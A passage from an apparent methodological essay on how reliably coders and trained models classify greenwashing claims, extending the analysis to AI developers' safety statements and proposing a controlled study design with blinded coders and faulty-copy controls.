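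The 2022 framework has 28 questions, from which researchers often choose a subset. One question in an online version, Climate Social Science Network's *Greenwashing Assessment Framework*, is whether any of the company's products, policies or public statements conflict with the claim. A "yes" produces the verdict "IT'S GREENWASHING". A large company will almost always have something that conflicts with a green claim, so the answer may depend on how long the coder searches. More than 260 studies cite the framework, but no one tested it empirically until Hill, Nemes and colleagues did so in *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* (2025), which also proposes a revision.

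Jennifer Jacquet, who worked on the meat and dairy study, acknowledges that the flagged claims are "not equal". In Trellis' *Why greenwashing studies create a catch-22 for companies*, she defends such surveys because they provide a baseline for measuring later changes and make people ask what a small project means for a company's total emissions. The baseline could be useful if later coders apply the same rules, which TerraChoice's analysts did not do with the hidden trade-off. Katie Anderson of the Environmental Defense Fund objects that climate progress is almost always incremental and that the framework treats incremental claims as potential greenwashing. Under it, an honest report of a small improvement can get the same flag as a net-zero promise without a plan.

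The asset manager Mirova makes a similar criticism of the seven indicators. They are yes-or-no flags, so a company that sets no target for supply-chain emissions gets the same mark whether those emissions are large or small in its industry. Mirova suggests a graded version, which would distinguish better between companies but also give coders more ways to disagree.

News reports can also state a finding more strongly than the researchers did. According to the meat and dairy study, the claims "could be classified as containing indicators of greenwashing". Inside Climate News' *Major Livestock and Animal Agriculture Companies Are Making Climate Promises* reports that the researchers categorise 98% of them "as greenwashing". If a study flagged an AI developer's claims as possibly vague, news reports could overstate that finding too.

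The problem also occurs in studies that use the older schemes. *Vi ljuger inte helt, men vi talar inte om hela sanningen* ("We aren't lying outright, but we aren't telling the whole truth"), a Swedish student thesis, applied the seven sins to a set of commercials and found a hidden trade-off, no proof and vagueness in every one. If two coders reached that result, kappa for those three sins would be zero divided by zero. Their agreement would be perfect, but it wouldn't show whether they can recognise a commercial without the sin.

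Baum (2010), the source of the 75% rate for magazine advertisements that Koch and Denner cite, analysed 247 advertisements in *It's not easy being green…Or is it?* and found more misleading claims in American magazines than in British ones. Two coders labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, which leaves more room for a scheme to distinguish cases. *From green advertising to greenwashing* (2023) repeated and extended the 1993 matrix study with Instagram posts by leading global corporations from 2019 to 2021. It classified more than 70% of the claims as misleading, unlike the earlier repeat with magazines. Neither abstract reports how often the coders agreed, so readers can't tell from the abstracts how much of a difference between countries or decades comes from the coders.

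### Specific or vague?

Better evidence on agreement comes from computer scientists who want to detect greenwashing automatically. They usually ask people to label a set of statements, train a language model on the labels, and test whether the model can reproduce labels it hasn't seen. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 such works and collected these results:

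| Question for the coders | Agreement between coders (alpha) | Score of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Does this marketing tweet make a green claim? | 0.82 | Above 84% |
| Does this paragraph from a company report make one? | 0.47 | Above 84% |
| Is this paragraph specific? | 0.17 | 77% |

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 or higher as reliable and anything below about 0.67 as too low even for tentative conclusions. An alpha of 0.17 means that the coders disagreed 83% as often as they would have by assigning labels at random.

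The coders mostly couldn't agree on the third question, whether a paragraph was specific, which is a problem for using vagueness as a category. They had a definition, under which a specific paragraph contains clear, tangible details about the company's own goals, actions or explanations. The researchers who collected these labels then used the share of unspecific commitments in company reports as a "Cheap Talk Index". Calamai and colleagues suspect that the task isn't well defined, and they recommend finding a more objective way to distinguish specific statements from vague ones.

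The gap between tweets and reports also matters because a system card is much more like a report than a tweet. The survey suggests that tweets may be easier to classify because they make sense on their own, while a paragraph from a report may depend on pages the coder hasn't seen.

Models can score well even when people disagree. They did about equally well on tweets and reports, although the coders agreed far less about reports. A model's score measures only how well it reproduces the labels, which may themselves be wrong, so a developer can't cite 84% as evidence that a detector recognises misleading claims. Much simpler models also had similar scores for specificity. In the study of tweets, small changes to letters or words affected the results, which suggests that the model relied on particular words. A company could probably evade such a detector by rewording its claims.

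Other tasks resemble other categories:

- Fibbing requires a coder to decide whether a record contradicts a claim. On a set of climate claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, models did poorly until researchers removed the ambiguous examples, and then reached about 80%.
- Political spin requires a coder to find out what a company thinks of a policy. On a dataset about companies' positions on climate policy, scores ranged from 31% to 57%, depending on how strictly the researchers counted.
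- Spotting excuses, such as denying responsibility for harm, is hard for people too. Human coders reached only about 70% on a dataset of these.

These scores aren't directly comparable, because the datasets have different numbers of labels. They do suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to vagueness.

*DeepGreen* (2025) uses language models to separate substantive from symbolic statements in Chinese companies' environmental disclosures, and combines the results with data on the companies' performance. It argues that such a system shouldn't be expected to be perfectly accurate, since people rarely agree perfectly when labelling something as subtle as greenwashing. That is fair, but imperfect agreement could mean 0.82 or 0.17, so the argument excuses a model's errors only to the extent that researchers have measured how much people disagree about the same statements.

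Agreement also depends on who classifies the statements. In *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (2025), five people labelled sustainability statements and three others verified the labels. All eight were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in corporate sustainability, based in Singapore. Their expertise should make them careful, but people with similar training may agree with each other more than with investors or customers.

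Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases, so most researchers have tested models on related tasks instead. They recommend building a dataset from the findings of regulators, courts and investigative journalists. Such a dataset would rely less on coders' opinions, but it would cover only cases that someone had investigated.

### Counting OpenAI's words

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), the largest study of an AI developer's language so far, examines how OpenAI used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" in public between December 2015 and July 2025, but it doesn't classify claims as misleading or sound. It draws on 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics".

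They first grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe" and "safely" were both grouped under safety, and counted how often each concept appeared each year. Next, they used software to group two- and three-word phrases with similar meanings, and labelled the groups by hand. Finally, they read the documents that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag, and recorded where and how OpenAI used the word.

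Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, when both concepts appeared most often, the count was 687 for safety and 7 for ethics. The word was more common in research publications (31 of 180), but mostly appeared in passing. One of the most frequent uses on the website was in the former job title of a new compliance officer. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word in the text.

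The counts for ethics are inconsistent. Eleven articles use the word once and the other five use it two or three times, which makes at least 21 uses, but the yearly counts total 16. The yearly counts may leave out some forms of the word, or they may be counts of articles rather than uses. Either way, ethics is very rare compared with safety.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that safety and risk dominate OpenAI's communication, and that this narrows the discussion to technical matters and compliance while pushing questions of justice aside. They also report "significant ethics washing", but their counts support this conclusion much less directly than the first. A company that rarely mentions ethics isn't exaggerating how ethical it is, and showing that its safety talk was misleading would require comparing it with what the company did, which they recommend for future research.

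Word counts also miss changes in meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, but mostly as a technical term in reinforcement learning, where it means a model's rule for choosing actions. When the word became common again in 2023, it more often meant rules and governance. A word count alone would have suggested an early interest in public policy, but the researchers noticed the change because they examined the surrounding phrases.

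At least two of the researchers decided together what to include in ambiguous cases. This may have prevented mistakes, but they report no measure of agreement between people coding independently. They published their code, so others can repeat the counts, though the manual reading is harder to repeat. The study covers only one company and ends more than a year before the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

### A test for safety claims

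A test of the greenwashing categories should start with a random sample of statements. Researchers could list every system card, launch post, safety framework and risk report that several developers published in one year, and draw the same number of statements from each developer and type of document. Testing the categories on famous disputes would make them look more useful than they are, because critics have already explained what was wrong with those statements.

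Dividing documents into statements is difficult because the division can change the classification. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance in longer conversations discloses a trade-off if it is treated as one statement, but if it is split in two, the first half looks like a hidden trade-off. Two people should therefore divide the documents independently, and the researchers should report how often their divisions match. Coders also need to see the passage around each statement, since OpenAI's heading "significantly safer" passes the vagueness question only because of the text below it.

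All coders should get the same evidence, such as the relevant pages of the system card and any outside evaluation. Otherwise, one coder may flag a claim that another clears simply because the first searched longer. Coders should also answer all seven questions about each statement, even after a "yes", so that disagreement over one question doesn't look like disagreement over two categories.

Hiding the developer's name would keep coders from judging a company's reputation. The researchers could write "the developer" and "Model A", and describe levels such as CB-2 in neutral words. Experts would still recognise some statements, so the researchers should ask them to guess the company. Better still, they could show the real names to a randomly chosen half of the coders. If coders who see no name accept "no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", but those who see OpenAI's or Anthropic's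 name reject it, the name is affecting their judgement.

The study needs both lay readers and experts, and the experts should include employees and critics of AI developers. Lay readers matter because a claim that is clear to an expert can mislead a customer. The Behavioural Insights Team (2023) showed advertisements for invented companies to a representative sample of 2,352 people, who gave companies higher ratings for green credentials when the advertisements were greenwashed. The effect was strongest among people who were most concerned about the environment. People who worry most about AI might likewise be the most easily reassured by talk of safety. Because lay readers may not notice when a statement misleads them, they should say what they think it means before they classify it, so that the researchers can compare that belief with the evidence.

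The controls are the most important part. People not involved in the coding would choose, say, 60 statements that are precise, documented and confirmed by an outside test. They would then make a faulty copy of each, for example by deleting a number, which makes the claim vague, or by deleting the sentence about a drawback, which creates a hidden trade-off. Each coder would see either the original or the copy. If coders flag 90% of the copies and 10% of the originals, the scheme works on these examples. If they flag 90% and 85%, it barely distinguishes faulty statements from sound ones, however well the coders agree.

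The researchers should decide before they start which results would count against the scheme:

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Coders flag the sound originals almost as often as the faulty copies | The whole scheme |
| Kappa for one category is below 0.6, although the sample contains many clear examples and many sound statements | That category |
| Coders judge the same words differently when they see the company's name | Studies that show coders the names |
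| Experts agree with each other, and so do lay readers, but the two groups disagree | Any verdict of "misleading" that doesn't specify the audience |
| A different order of questions changes which company has the most vague claims | Rankings of companies |

The 0.6 threshold is a judgement call, and a regulator who wanted to fine a company should demand a higher one. The condition about clear examples is needed because rare categories make kappa unstable, as the example with 200 claims showed. If only four statements in a random sample are fibs, the researchers can't learn much about fibbing from it and need to add more fibs.

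At ten minutes per statement, classifying 300 statements would take each coder 50 hours. A language model could do the same work in much less time, but it would need to pass the same controls, and a model from one of the developers under study would be an awkward choice.

Coders seem most likely to disagree about vagueness, given the alpha of 0.17 for classifying paragraphs as specific or vague. Narrower questions might improve agreement. Coders who can't agree on whether "significantly safer" is vague could probably agree on whether the passage gives a number, names the older model and identifies the test.
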